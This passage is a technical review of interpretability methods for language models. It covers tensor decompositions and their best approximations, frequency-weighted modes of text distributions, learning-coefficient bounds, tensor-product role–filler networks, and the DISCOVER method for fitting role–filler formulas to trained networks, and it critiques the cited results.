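For example, take a vocabulary of two tokens with the one-hot vectors A and B, and give a score of 1 to every trigram with exactly one B, and 0 to the rest. The weights are

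A ⊗ A ⊗ B + A ⊗ B ⊗ A + B ⊗ A ⊗ A,

and no sum of two simple products equals this. But de Silva and Lim give a formula with only two products that comes as close as we like:

n (A + B/n) ⊗ (A + B/n) ⊗ (A + B/n) − n A ⊗ A ⊗ A.

With n = 100, trigrams with one B score exactly 1, those with two score 0.01, BBB scores 0.0001 and AAA scores 0. The errors keep shrinking as n grows, so there is no best approximation. The components also become harder to read as the fit improves. With n = 100, one component scores AAA at 100 and the other at −100, which cancel to give the correct score of 0.

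De Silva and Lim prove that tensors without a best rank-two approximation fill a positive volume, so a randomly chosen tensor can be one of them, and that changing the measure of error does not solve the problem. No 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank three has a best rank-two approximation, as *The Fascinating World of 2 × 2 × 2 Tensors* (2025) also explains. Matrices always have a best approximation of any given rank, and every tensor has a best rank-one approximation.

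A researcher can turn the tensor into a matrix by cutting each sequence in two, with the first part indexing the rows and the second part indexing the columns. The matrix has a best low-rank approximation, but cutting the sequences at a different point can give different components.

### The modes of a text

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) start from the token product with one-hot vectors, averaged over all sequences in a text. The entries of the resulting tensor are n-gram probabilities, as in the tensor on which Zhang and colleagues built their language model. Chen and Murfet then split each sequence after k tokens and convert the tensor into a map from each context x to the probabilities q(y|x) of all possible continuations y. The singular value decomposition of this map gives the modes, each of which pairs a pattern over contexts with a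 pattern over continuations.

The result depends on how we measure the length of a vector of contexts. Chen and Murfet use the inner product

⟨u, v⟩ = Σₓ u(x) v(x) / q(x),

where q(x) is the probability of context x. This is equivalent to multiplying the column for each context by √q(x) and then decomposing the matrix in the ordinary way. By the Eckart–Young theorem, truncation then minimizes

Σₓ q(x) Σᵧ (q(y|x) − p(y|x))²,

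where p is the approximation. An error therefore counts in proportion to how often its context occurs.

For example, suppose that three equally frequent contexts have these continuations.

| Context | cold | mild | hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| winter is | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| spring is | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| summer is | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The singular values are 0.577, 0.462 and 0.231. The first mode gives each word a probability of one third in every context. The second contrasts "cold" with "hot". It has opposite signs for winter and summer and no effect on spring. The third contrasts "mild" with both "cold" and "hot". For "winter is", the three modes add up as follows.

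| | cold | mild | hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mode | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Second mode | 0.400 | 0 | −0.400 |
| Third mode | 0.067 | −0.133 | 0.067 |
| **Sum** | **0.8** | **0.2** | **0** |

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case where a full stop precedes either a capitalized word or a new line. One mode contrasts these two continuations, and a context that allows both has no weight in it, however strongly the context favours one of them. Zero weight in this mode therefore doesn't mean that a context is unrelated to capital letters.

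### The effective distribution

If we drop the third mode in the weather example, the probabilities after "winter is" become 0.733, 0.333 and −0.067. The second mode subtracts too much from "hot", and the third no longer corrects it. Chen and Murfet point out that plain truncation can give negative values. A simple repair is to replace them with zero and rescale the rest, which gives 0.688, 0.312 and 0.

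Chen and Murfet prefer a different repair. They choose the probability distribution that has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original, among those that can be built from the remaining patterns. This divergence is a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts samples from another. For "winter is", the chosen distribution, which they call the effective distribution, assigns probability two thirds to "cold", one third to "mild" and zero to "hot".

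After "spring is", the effective distribution gives each of the three words a probability of one third. Truncation keeps the contrast between winter and summer but discards the fact that spring is usually mild. Someone who saw only this distribution might conclude that the text contained no pattern about spring, even though "mild" was three times as likely as either alternative.

### How frequency weighting changes the order

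The modes are easiest to interpret when the contexts in a group S always lead to the same continuation y and no other context does. Chen and Murfet call this a collective bigram. Their Lemma 5.6 gives its singular value as √q(y) √|S|, where q(y) is the probability of y and |S| is the number of contexts in the group.

The factor √|S| is a mistake. After weighting, the row for y has the entry √q(s) under each context s in S, and zeros elsewhere. No other row has a nonzero entry in those columns, so this row is a component by itself, and its singular value is its length:

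√(Σ q(s)) = √q(y).

The sum equals q(y) because y occurs only after the contexts in S. The paper's proof uses the probability of y where it should use the probability of each context, which makes no difference when S contains only one context. The lemma would give a singular value of 1.41 to a continuation with probability 0.5 and four contexts. This is impossible because the squares of all the singular values add up to Σₓ q(x) Σᵧ q(y|x)², which cannot exceed 1.

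Without weighting, each √q(s) in the row becomes 1, and the singular value becomes √|S|. It then depends only on how many different contexts there are. Suppose a small text has three groups of contexts, each with one certain continuation:

| Contexts | Continuation | Total probability | Weighted | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| according | to | 0.6 | 0.775 | 1 |
| instead, regardless | of | 0.3 | 0.548 | 1.41 |
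| however, therefore, moreover | comma | 0.1 | 0.316 | 1.73 |

The last two columns give the singular values. Truncation removes the comma first and "to" last with weighting, and the order reverses without weighting. If we keep a single mode, the weighted version predicts 60 per cent of the text correctly and the unweighted version only 10 per cent. Both truncations are best approximations by the Eckart–Young theorem, but they minimize different errors.

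This matters for the examples that Chen and Murfet computed from the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, because they did not weight those matrices by frequency. They present the results as an indication of the patterns to expect. For contexts of two tokens, they sampled 15,000 documents and kept the contexts that occurred at least ten times. One mode, with a singular value of 46.18, links contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" almost entirely to the next token "to".

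We can estimate the number of contexts in this mode in two ways. In an unweighted group S, each context has a coefficient of 1/√|S| in the context pattern. Chen and Murfet report a coefficient of 0.0216, which gives about 2,140 contexts, and squaring 46.18 gives about 2,130. These estimates agree well, so the mode is close to an unweighted group of about 2,100 distinct contexts that nearly always precede "to". A context that occurred ten times counts as much in this mode as one that occurred thousands of times.

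Other modes are equally easy to read. In one, with a singular value of 22.45 (about 500 contexts), a closing bracket follows contexts such as "(ii" and "(v". In another, computed with three tokens on each side of the cut, the continuation is ", and the", with a singular value of 5.58 (about 31 contexts). A mode's singular value measures how varied its contexts are, not how much of the text the pattern explains. The modes describe the Pile itself, since Chen and Murfet computed them without a network.

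### Simple rules can be hard to compress

Truncation does not always keep simple rules and discard the exceptions. Under the rule "repeat the same token", if every context is a single token, the table of probabilities has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the identity matrix, which has full rank, so any truncation loses part of the rule. The same matrix is the set of weights that detects a repeated token in a token product.

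The identity matrix, which maps each token to itself, has singular values that are all 1. With 1,000 equally frequent tokens, frequency weighting reduces each of them to 0.032. The best approximation with 100 components preserves only 10 per cent of the sum of their squares, the lowest share possible for a matrix of these dimensions. Because the singular values are equal, the choice of components is arbitrary. An equally good approximation could keep the mapping for 100 tokens and lose it for the other 900, or blur it across all of them. By contrast, the rule "the next token is always 'the'" needs only one component.

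When tokens differ in frequency, the weighted singular values are √q(x), so truncation keeps the repetition of common tokens and discards the repetition of rare ones. The truncated table would look like a list of memorized pairs such as "the the" and "of of", with no sign that the original applied one rule to every token.

However, networks compute scores, called logits, rather than storing tables of probabilities. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A table of scores can have a much lower rank than the table of probabilities it produces. For example, give four tokens the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and let the score of y after x be ten times the dot product of their vectors. This table of scores has rank two, but after the softmax each token follows itself with a probability above 0.999,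 and the table of probabilities has rank four. Rank two is also enough for larger vocabularies if we place the tokens around a circle and replace ten with a large enough number.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured the rank of such scores in real models. Each row of their tables is the beginning of a text, which they call a history, and each column pairs a possible future with a candidate for the token after it. Each entry is the logarithm of that token's probability, minus the average log probability over all tokens. They used up to 10,000 histories and as many futures, and kept 50 candidate tokens for each future.

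The singular values fell approximately as a power law, σᵢ ≈ C i^(−α), with α ≈ 0.536 for the model OLMo-7B. Golowich and colleagues emphasize that α exceeds ½, which keeps the sum of the squared singular values finite however large the table grows. Any chosen relative accuracy therefore requires only a fixed number of components, regardless of the table's size. In an untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1B, α was only about 0.374, so training creates this structure.

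But a fixed number can still be enormous. If the power law with α = 0.536 held exactly, the first 500 components would contain about three quarters of the squared size of a table with 10,000 components, but only 39 per cent of an infinite table's. Reaching 90 per cent of the infinite table's squared size would take more than ten trillion components. These figures are very sensitive to α, and squared size is not the same as predictive accuracy. Still, a power law has no sharp drop separating structure from noise, so the researcher has to choose where to cut.

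The components that remain contain information about contexts. Golowich and colleagues found that histories with similar rows usually had similar meanings. They also expressed the row for one history as a weighted sum of the rows for other histories, then used the same weights to combine the model's predictions for those other histories. This let them generate continuations of the original history without showing it to the model during generation. The method worked better than an earlier version of the model, even when the other histories were random sequences of tokens. Low-rank structure can therefore be useful for prediction without giving people readable rules.

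### Whether measurements of networks ignore small modes

Chen and Murfet also argue that estimates of the local learning coefficient λ, which are used to study trained networks, respond only to the larger modes of the text. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε decreases, apart from a logarithmic factor. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings work almost equally well. Researchers estimate λ by letting the weights move randomly near their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss.

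The theorem compares the estimate for the original text with the estimate for its effective distribution. Suppose that the switch changes the gradient of the loss by less than A, and the loss itself by less than B, for all weights that the random walk visits. With a constant step size and enough data, the two estimates then very probably differ by no more than about

nβ Q A / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβ B.

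Here Q and M limit how fast the loss and its gradient can change, while nβ and γ are settings of the random walk. Recent experiments on the model Pythia-6.9B used nβ = 10 and γ = 300. Chen and Murfet consider a Q below 10 reasonable. With Q = 10 the bound is 100A/(30 − M) + 20B, so if A and B are small, the estimate hardly depends on the discarded modes.

With these settings, the bound requires M to be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of M for large transformers, and they cite a value of 150 for a small image network. They suggest that other settings could bring the requirement closer to that value. A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes the network's loss hardly responds to the small modes, which is what we would most like to know. Chen and Murfet give reasons to expect this, including that networks have limited capacity and tend to learn coarse distinctions before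 fine ones, but they do not measure A or B. If the estimates ignore small modes, we cannot use them to determine whether a network has learned those modes.

Gordon and colleagues looked for traces of modes in a network more directly. They estimated how each attention head of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, would respond if a given token in a given context became slightly more common in the data. In theory, this response is a weighted sum of the responses to the modes, so tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should produce similar responses. Among 780,000 tokens in context, they found 510 clusters that people could interpret. One contains words like "However" and "Therefore" after a full stop, and another contains opening brackets after function names. Half of the clusters matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in a somewhat larger model.

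This is good evidence that the network treats contexts of the same class alike, but weaker evidence for the connection to modes. Gordon and colleagues infer the modes from the clusters because, as they acknowledge, nobody can compute the modes directly without the full conditional distribution of the text. Two kinds of context can also fall into one cluster because the network has not learned to tell them apart.

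### What a missing n-gram means

We can calculate how much a truncated table says about a single n-gram. No entry of a matrix is larger than its largest singular value, and the largest singular value of the discarded part is σᵣ₊₁. With frequency weighting, the error in the probability of y after x is therefore at most

σᵣ₊₁ / √q(x).

If the first discarded singular value, σᵣ₊₁, is 0.01, the error is at most 0.1 for a context that makes up 1% of all contexts. For a context that makes up 0.01%, the limit is 1, so the truncated table could assign zero probability to a continuation that is certain. Most contexts of several tokens are rarer than that. Without weighting, the limit is σᵣ₊₁ for every context. In the Pile matrix with three tokens on each side, the 37th singular value was 5.05, so a cut at that point would guarantee nothing about any individual n-gram.

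The same problem arises when researchers truncate a network's own vectors. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. But when the researchers kept only the top two principal components of the hidden vectors (the directions in which the vectors vary most), the easy property could still be read perfectly, while the hard one could be read no better than chance. Accuracy on the hard property stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

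Truncation can discard a small component that still controls the network's output. When Lampinen and colleagues moved the hidden vectors along the discarded direction for the hard property, the network changed its answers about that property but not about the others. This took a smaller push than changing its answers about the easy property.

Truncation can also preserve a model's predictions on familiar data but not on new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. They then truncated the vectors that the second layer uses to compute its attention scores. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on nesting patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect,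 but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

They found a similar gap in models trained on Java programs to predict code one character at a time. The researchers simplified one attention head at a time by keeping 16 of its 64 dimensions, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same in cases where the original was right. Agreement was lowest for words that had appeared earlier in the program. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these words to 75 per cent for Java and 61 per cent for languages that the model had not seen. This head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Like the identity matrix, copying has to work for every token, so it plausibly needs many dimensions.

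Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one part at a time, but their results are still a reason to test a truncated model on inputs that differ from those used to fit it.

A truncated table can support the claim that certain contexts have similar continuations, as the 2,100 contexts before "to" do. But the full model may have learned an n-gram that is missing from the table, either individually or through a general rule such as copying. Checking this requires running the full model on that n-gram.

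## Networks built with explicit roles and fillers

A designer can build a network that has to bind fillers to roles, and let training determine the vectors. The network's own representation is then the sum of these role–filler bindings. We know in advance which of its numbers describe roles, but not what the roles mean, because nothing in the training data names them.

### One symbol and one role for each word

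Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017), in *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, introduced the Tensor Product Recurrent Network. They started from BiDAF, a strong question-answering system of the time, and replaced its recurrent layer for reading words in context. The new layer processes each word in four steps:

1. It computes weights a₁, a₂, … for 100 possible symbols, and b₁, b₂, … for 20 possible roles. All the weights lie between 0 and 1, and they depend on the word's embedding and the layer's output for the previous word.
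2. It adds up learned vectors using these weights. This gives a filler, s = Σ aⱼ sⱼ, and a role, r = Σ bₖ rₖ, with ten entries each.
3. It binds the two into the 10 × 10 table s ⊗ r.
4. It passes the 100 entries of the table to the later layers, and to the computation for the next word.

Multiplying out the product gives

s ⊗ r = Σⱼ Σₖ aⱼ bₖ (sⱼ ⊗ rₖ),

which is a role–filler sum over all 2,000 possible pairs. To push the layer towards choosing a single pair, Palangi and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective for each set of weights:

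Σ aᵢ²(1 − aᵢ)² + (Σ aᵢ² − 1)².

The first part of the penalty is zero only if every weight is 0 or 1, and the second is then zero only if exactly one weight is 1. Two weights of 0.5, for example, give a penalty of 0.375. Since the penalty applies only during training, the choices are only approximately discrete. The network also keeps a separate table for each word, whereas Smolensky's construction adds the words of a sentence together.

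Twenty role vectors with ten entries each cannot be linearly independent, so exact unbinding is impossible. A researcher can still use the weights b to see which role the layer selected, without unbinding anything.

Palangi and colleagues trained the network on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each answered by a stretch of the article's text. The data contained no grammatical labels. On the test set, the network gave exactly the right answer 66.6 per cent of the time, compared with 67.1 per cent for BiDAF. On the validation set, it scored 63.8 per cent and BiDAF 62.8 per cent. Better systems already existed in 2017.

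Palangi and colleagues concluded that interpretability need not reduce performance. However, the scores behind this conclusion came from a version with 600 symbols, 100 roles and additional gates, while the version they interpreted had only 100 symbols and 20 roles. The scores therefore do not show that the smaller version was equally accurate.

### How well the roles matched grammar

Palangi and colleagues interpreted each role by looking at the words in the questions for which that role's weight exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold separately for each role.

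| Role | Interpretation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | determiner | 96% of the words in this role were determiners; 70% of "a", "an" and "the" took it |
| 17 | verb or adjective | 82% of the words in this role were verbs or adjectives; 4% of verbs took it |
| 10 | plural | every "areas" was above the threshold and every "area" below it |
| 6 | subject | high for 111 of 124 "he" and all 77 "they", but for only 1 of 27 "him" and none of 34 "them" |

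A word's role is a good guide to its grammatical category, but words in the same category often have different roles. For example, a word with role 17 is probably a verb or an adjective, but most verbs have some other role.

The evidence for roles 10 and 6 is also weaker than it looks. "He" and "him" are different words with different embeddings, so a layer that assigned a fixed role to each word could produce the same figures. A better test would compare the roles assigned to the same noun as subject and as object.

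The name of the television series *Doctor Who* provides one such test. It is usually a proper name, but in a phrase like "the first Doctor Who" it acts as a common noun. Role 7 separated the two uses with 7 errors in 185 cases, compared with 46 errors for a standard grammatical tagger and 18 for always guessing "proper name". Here the role does depend on context, though the test covers only one name.

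The symbols were less consistent. Symbol 27 attracted occupations such as "composer" and "mathematician", but also "strict". Symbol 29 attracted every "March" and "June" but no "May" or "September", and the words closest to it included many years as well as "kilometre" and "slavery". Palangi and colleagues found no clear meaning for some symbols, including one that attracted "phrase", "wrong" and "God".

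In one case, a symbol seemed to explain a mistake. Asked what type of television show *Doctor Who* is, the network answered "Time Lord". It had given the "Who" in the title the symbol it normally used for question words, as if the question were who the Doctor was. Confirming this explanation would require changing the symbol and seeing whether the answer changed too.

### Roles inside attention heads

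Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, added roles to a transformer. An ordinary attention head collects information from other tokens into one vector. In their TP-Transformer, this vector is the filler v. The head also computes a role vector r from the token that is collecting the information, and the layer adds up the results from its eight heads:

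Σₕ [Wₕ(vₕ ⊙ rₕ) + cₕ].

The entry-by-entry product vₕ ⊙ rₕ is the diagonal of the full table vₕ ⊗ rₕ. It keeps only 64 of the table's 4,096 entries, so a sum of these products is a compressed role–filler sum.

Schlag and colleagues trained the model on 120 million mathematics problems written as strings of characters. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Model | Parameters | Similar problems | Harder problems |
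|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 44.2 million | 79.5 | 53.3 |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.9 | 54.7 |
| Smaller TP-Transformer | 43.0 million | 80.5 | 52.0 |

The full model set a record, but a version about the same size as the ordinary transformer led by only one point on similar problems and did slightly worse on the harder ones, which included larger numbers and longer expressions.

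To see what the roles meant, the researchers took 128 arithmetic problems, collected the role vectors from one randomly chosen head in the last layer of the encoder, and sorted them into 20 clusters. Digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into different clusters. When one fraction was divided by another, the second fraction's numerator and denominator digits swapped clusters, which makes sense because dividing by c/d is the same as multiplying by d/c. The researchers identified these clusters by eye and did not measure how often the pattern held.

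A more basic difficulty is that, as with the tensor trains, the network's behaviour does not determine the numbers we want to interpret. The role (2, 1) and the filler (3, 4) have the elementwise product (6, 4), and so do the role (20, 1) and the filler (0.3, 4). We can therefore multiply one row of the weights that compute the roles by ten and divide the matching row for the fillers by ten without changing the network's outputs. The role vectors would then lie at different distances from one another and could fall into different clusters.

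Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, compared the trained TP-Transformer with an ordinary transformer. They tested whether the vector at an operator, such as the plus sign in (3 + 4)/7, encodes the result of that operation. If it does, plus signs with similar sums should have similar vectors. The correlation between the distances between vectors and the differences between results was 0.310 for the TP-Transformer and 0.314 for the ordinary transformer. With the results of a different operator in the same problem, the correlations fell to 0.122 and 0.167. Both networks therefore represented intermediate results to some extent, and explicit roles made no clear difference. The TP-Transformer solved more of the arithmetic problems in the original test set (83 against 61 per cent), but it had also trained for more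 than twice as many steps.

### A dictionary of roles

Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021), in *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, gave each layer of a TP-Transformer a dictionary of 50 learned role vectors. Each head computes its role as a weighted average of these vectors. Even without a penalty like that of Palangi and colleagues, more than 90 per cent of these averages gave a single role a weight above 0.98.

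On a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the dictionary model scored 35.8 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. An ordinary transformer scored 34.5, and a version with the unrestricted roles of Schlag and colleagues scored 32.0. The dictionary model also beat the ordinary transformer on two of the three other collections and about matched it on the third. The unrestricted version did worst on all four collections.

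Jiang and colleagues argue that the roles mainly hold syntax and the fillers mainly hold meaning. They tested this by training small nonlinear classifiers to predict properties of the word the model was about to write. The table gives F1 scores for the last layer.

| Property | Ordinary transformer | Roles only | Fillers only | After binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 73.3 | 56.0 | 73.9 | 74.5 |
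| Grammatical relation | 86.1 | 60.8 | 86.8 | 86.6 |
| Agent, patient etc. | 78.1 | 71.8 | 79.2 | 78.2 |
| Type of name | 73.3 | 42.2 | 76.1 | 73.8 |

The roles contain grammatical information, though they are weakest on types of name, where meaning matters most. The fillers contain more grammatical information than the roles do, so looking for syntax only in the roles would miss much of it. The fillers' advantage is expected because the model computes each role from the filler, which must already contain whatever determines the role.

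Each of a layer's eight heads selects from a dictionary of 50 roles, so a token's complete role in that layer is one of 50⁸ combinations, or about 39 trillion. Jiang and colleagues describe the model as more interpretable because classifiers predict grammar slightly better from its vectors, but that result doesn't show what any individual role means.

### Roles with a meaning fixed in advance

The designer can avoid this problem by assigning the roles a meaning before training. In *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023) built a network that stores trees as tensors, with positions in the tree as the roles. A trained controller chooses a sequence of tree operations, which a researcher can read as a program, and the network carries them out as matrix operations. On artificial language tasks that differed from the training data,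 it scored 100 per cent, while the ordinary networks they tested scored below 30 per cent.

The successor model in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024) uses fixed operations, but a transformer still chooses among them. The model generalized on some tasks but not on others.

Fixed roles also require someone to supply the structure. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (Schwartz, Tyers and colleagues, 2020) proposed taking it from analysers, software that splits words into meaningful parts. That is feasible for languages with good analysers, such as the Yupik languages in the study, but no one has written a complete set of rules for ordinary English.

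### A transformer programmed by hand

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, went further and used no training. They wanted to explain how a transformer could learn in context, that is, pick up a pattern from an example in its input without any change to its weights. For instance, the input may show that "B C V D E" becomes "D E V B C", followed by a new string, "F G V J K L". The correct answer is "J K L V F G", with the parts on either side of V swapped.

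In their network, the vector for each token is a role–filler sum. The roles are variables such as "symbol" and "region", and the fillers are their values. After the network has analysed the input, the vector for J in the new question includes

J ⊗ symbol + question ⊗ region + second ⊗ part.

Smolensky and colleagues wrote 29 rules, each with a condition and an action, and a compiler turned each rule into the weights of one attention layer. Suppose the network has just written J. One rule continues the current part as follows:

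1. The query asks for a token in the new question that comes just after J and is not the first in its part.
2. All variables and values have one-hot vectors, so the dot product of the query with another token's key counts how many of the three requirements that token meets. The network divides this count by three and accepts only a result of 1. Here only K qualifies.
3. The layer adds twice the vector for K's symbol and part to the current vector. The symbol variable now holds J with strength 1 and K with strength 2.
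4. A final step keeps only the strongest value of each variable, so K replaces J, and the network writes K.

When a part is finished, another rule consults the example to find out which part comes next.

The programmed network solved all 1,000 problems in each of four test sets, some of which had unfamiliar symbols, longer parts or more parts than the training problems. A small transformer trained on the task solved nearly all problems of the familiar kind, but fewer than 1 per cent of those with unfamiliar symbols and 22 per cent of those with seven parts. GPT-4, the best of 12 language models tested in autumn 2024, solved 75 of 100 basic problems, but this is weak evidence about current models. The programmed network's perfect score confirms that its rules and compiler work, but comparing it with trained networks is not quite fair, because it was written for the general case and no problem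 is unfamiliar to it.

This is still a substantial answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who asked for a system in which the structure of the symbols causes the behaviour. This network is built so that it does, and we can trace the effect of every weight. Smolensky and colleagues also prove that rules of this kind can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

The result does not show how trained language models solve such problems. Smolensky and colleagues state in the 2025 journal version that their work is about what transformers can compute, not what they can learn. Their network also differs from an ordinary transformer. It has no feed-forward layers, each layer has a single head that attends to exactly one token, and one of its rules requires looking ahead in the text. Training might never produce these rules, or it might produce others that give the same answers. The proof of generality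 makes the second possibility more serious, since a system that can express every computation can imitate a trained model's behaviour in many ways.

The programmed network gives researchers precise hypotheses to test in a trained model. Each rule implies which positions some attention head should attend to and what its vectors should contain, up to a linear transformation.

### Whether to build the structure in

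The main argument for explicit roles is that researchers know where to look. In the network of Palangi and colleagues, a researcher can read a word's role from 20 numbers, while in an ordinary network they must first find the right directions among hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support* (2025) cites several studies in which built-in structure also helped networks learn abstract reasoning from less data.

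The argument against these networks is that labelling a slot does not determine what training puts into it. A role may cover only 4 per cent of verbs, and the fillers may end up encoding grammar. The role–filler formula is exact when the network binds roles to fillers, but the next layer can mix the result with other information. For learned roles, the evidence so far mostly concerns decoding, the weakest of the four tests of inspectability.

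The case for building structure into networks has also become somewhat less pressing. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that large language models now generalize in ways that once seemed to require built-in symbols. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues, and also Zhang and McCoy, reported role–filler structure in networks not designed to have it.

The trained role–filler networks described here were small and most learned a single task, so it is hard to say whether explicit roles would still be competitive. Work on the designs continues, and *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026), for example, develops tensor memories for nested roles. The nearest recent comparison in language modelling is *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), which tests a different kind of readable component. The feed-forward layers of its 125-million-parameter model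 combine features by explicit logical operations. After two passes through the training data, the model's perplexity was within 0.04 of an ordinary model's, but it did worse on a test of grammar, and that gap had grown since the first pass. Readable components may therefore worsen overall prediction only slightly at this size, but a model with similar perplexity can still be worse at a particular ability.

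## Fitting a role–filler formula to a trained network

An ordinary network has no labelled slots for roles and fillers, but researchers can fit the formula h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b to its hidden vectors. McCoy and colleagues call this method DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". Earlier papers call the fitted model a Tensor Product Decomposition Network or a Tensor Product Encoder. All of these methods fit the role–filler sum, not the token product.

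### The procedure

Take a network that reverses lists of up to six letters and has a hidden vector with 64 entries. The test has six steps:

1. Train the network and freeze it, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run the encoder on many lists and record the hidden vector for each.
3. Choose a role scheme, such as right-to-left position.
4. Start with random numbers for the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b. Adjust them step by step to reduce the mean squared difference between the formula's vectors and the recorded ones.
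5. Compute the formula's vectors for new lists and give them to the decoder in place of the encoder's vectors, without any further training.
6. Count how often the decoder writes the whole list correctly, which gives the reconstruction accuracy.

The last two steps matter because the error in step 4 counts all differences between vectors equally, while the decoder may respond to only some of them. Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to six small recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers. On average, it explained 94 per cent of the variation in the hidden vectors. The remaining 6 per cent hardly affected these tasks, since the decoders still gave the right output 99.97 per cent of the time.

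A good fit is not guaranteed, because the formula has far fewer adjustable numbers than the data it is fitted to. In the letter experiments of McCoy and colleagues, the filler and role vectors had 20 entries each, so W had 64 × 400 = 25,600 numbers. With bidirectional roles, the whole formula had about 26,600 adjustable numbers, and it had to match 50,000 training vectors containing 3.2 million numbers in total.

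### The first fits

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 and applied it to recurrent networks that processed lists of one to six digits. The table gives the reconstruction accuracy, in per cent, for networks that read and wrote from left to right. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the two ends, so that 4 3 6 5 1 3 becomes 4 3 3 1 6 5.

| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbour | Bag of words |
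|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87 | 11 | 99 | 28 | 0 |
| Reverse | 6 | 99 | 100 | 18 | 0 |
| Interleave | 27 | 18 | 99 | 63 | 0 |
| Sort | 90 | 90 | 92 | 88 | 89 |

The best role scheme depends on the task. A network that reverses lists mainly needs each digit's distance from the end, and one that interleaves them needs the distance from both ends. Sorting does not depend on the original order, so the bag of words does almost as well as any other scheme.

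The decoder influenced the roles more than the encoder did. With a left-to-right encoder and a decoder that wrote its output as a tree, tree positions gave 88 per cent accuracy on copying, and no other role scheme exceeded 11 per cent. When the encoder and decoder were both bidirectional, no scheme exceeded 18 per cent. That network may have had no reliable code for order, since it copied only 83 per cent of lists correctly, or it may have used roles that nobody tried.

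Two other experiments on reversal agree with the algebra. Accuracy rose with the length of the role vectors up to six entries, the fewest that allow six independent roles, and then levelled off. The matrix W was also essential. With ten entries per filler and six per role, the table was already the same size as the hidden vector, but accuracy was 0.02 per cent without W and 99 per cent with it.

The method was less successful on four networks that encoded English sentences. One of them, InferSent, is a recurrent network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained a classifier to make the same kind of judgement from InferSent's original vectors, then gave it the fitted vectors instead. Its answers matched those for the originals 77 per cent of the time with left-to-right roles and 71 per cent with a bag of words. No scheme worked well for Skip-thought,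 another of the four. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues suggest that these networks' training tasks did not depend much on sentence structure.

### Learning the roles

Sometimes none of the obvious role schemes fits. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) studied a recurrent network that translated commands into actions, such as "jump opposite left" into "turn left, turn left, jump". The network was right on 98.5 per cent of test commands, but the best of six fixed role schemes, neighbour roles, gave a reconstruction accuracy of only 44 per cent. Bidirectional roles gave 11 per cent.

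They therefore let a second network choose the roles. It reads the whole command and gives each word a weighted average of up to 50 learned role vectors, with a penalty based on that of Palangi and colleagues pushing the average towards a single role. Reconstruction accuracy rose to 94.8 per cent. It was still 92.4 per cent when they kept only each word's highest-weighted role and refitted the formula.

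The second network used just 16 of the 50 roles. Soulos and colleagues studied how it assigned them and wrote 47 rules that predict every role correctly for 98.7 per cent of commands. Some roles are easy to understand. Role 30 marks only the word "and", and role 8 marks the word immediately before "after" in commands that contain it. Other roles have several uses. Role 46 can mark the last word of a command that contains "after", but it marks "jump" in "jump left".

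A network that chooses roles after reading the whole command could do part of the encoding itself, so a good fit would be less impressive. The rules largely remove this worry because they predict the roles without that network. Each rule is a short English sentence, but Soulos and colleagues acknowledge that the learned scheme as a whole is not intuitive. They suggest that its complexity may explain why such networks often fail on new kinds of commands.

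Learned roles gave a smaller error than any fixed scheme for three of the four English sentence encoders, but the improvement over a bag of words was mostly modest. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence of compositional structure in these networks.

### Letter sequences in four kinds of network

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues tested whether the early results depended on recurrent networks. They trained four kinds of network to copy, reverse and interleave lists of up to six letters:

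- a multilayer perceptron, which processes all positions at once through a fixed series of layers
- a GRU, which is recurrent
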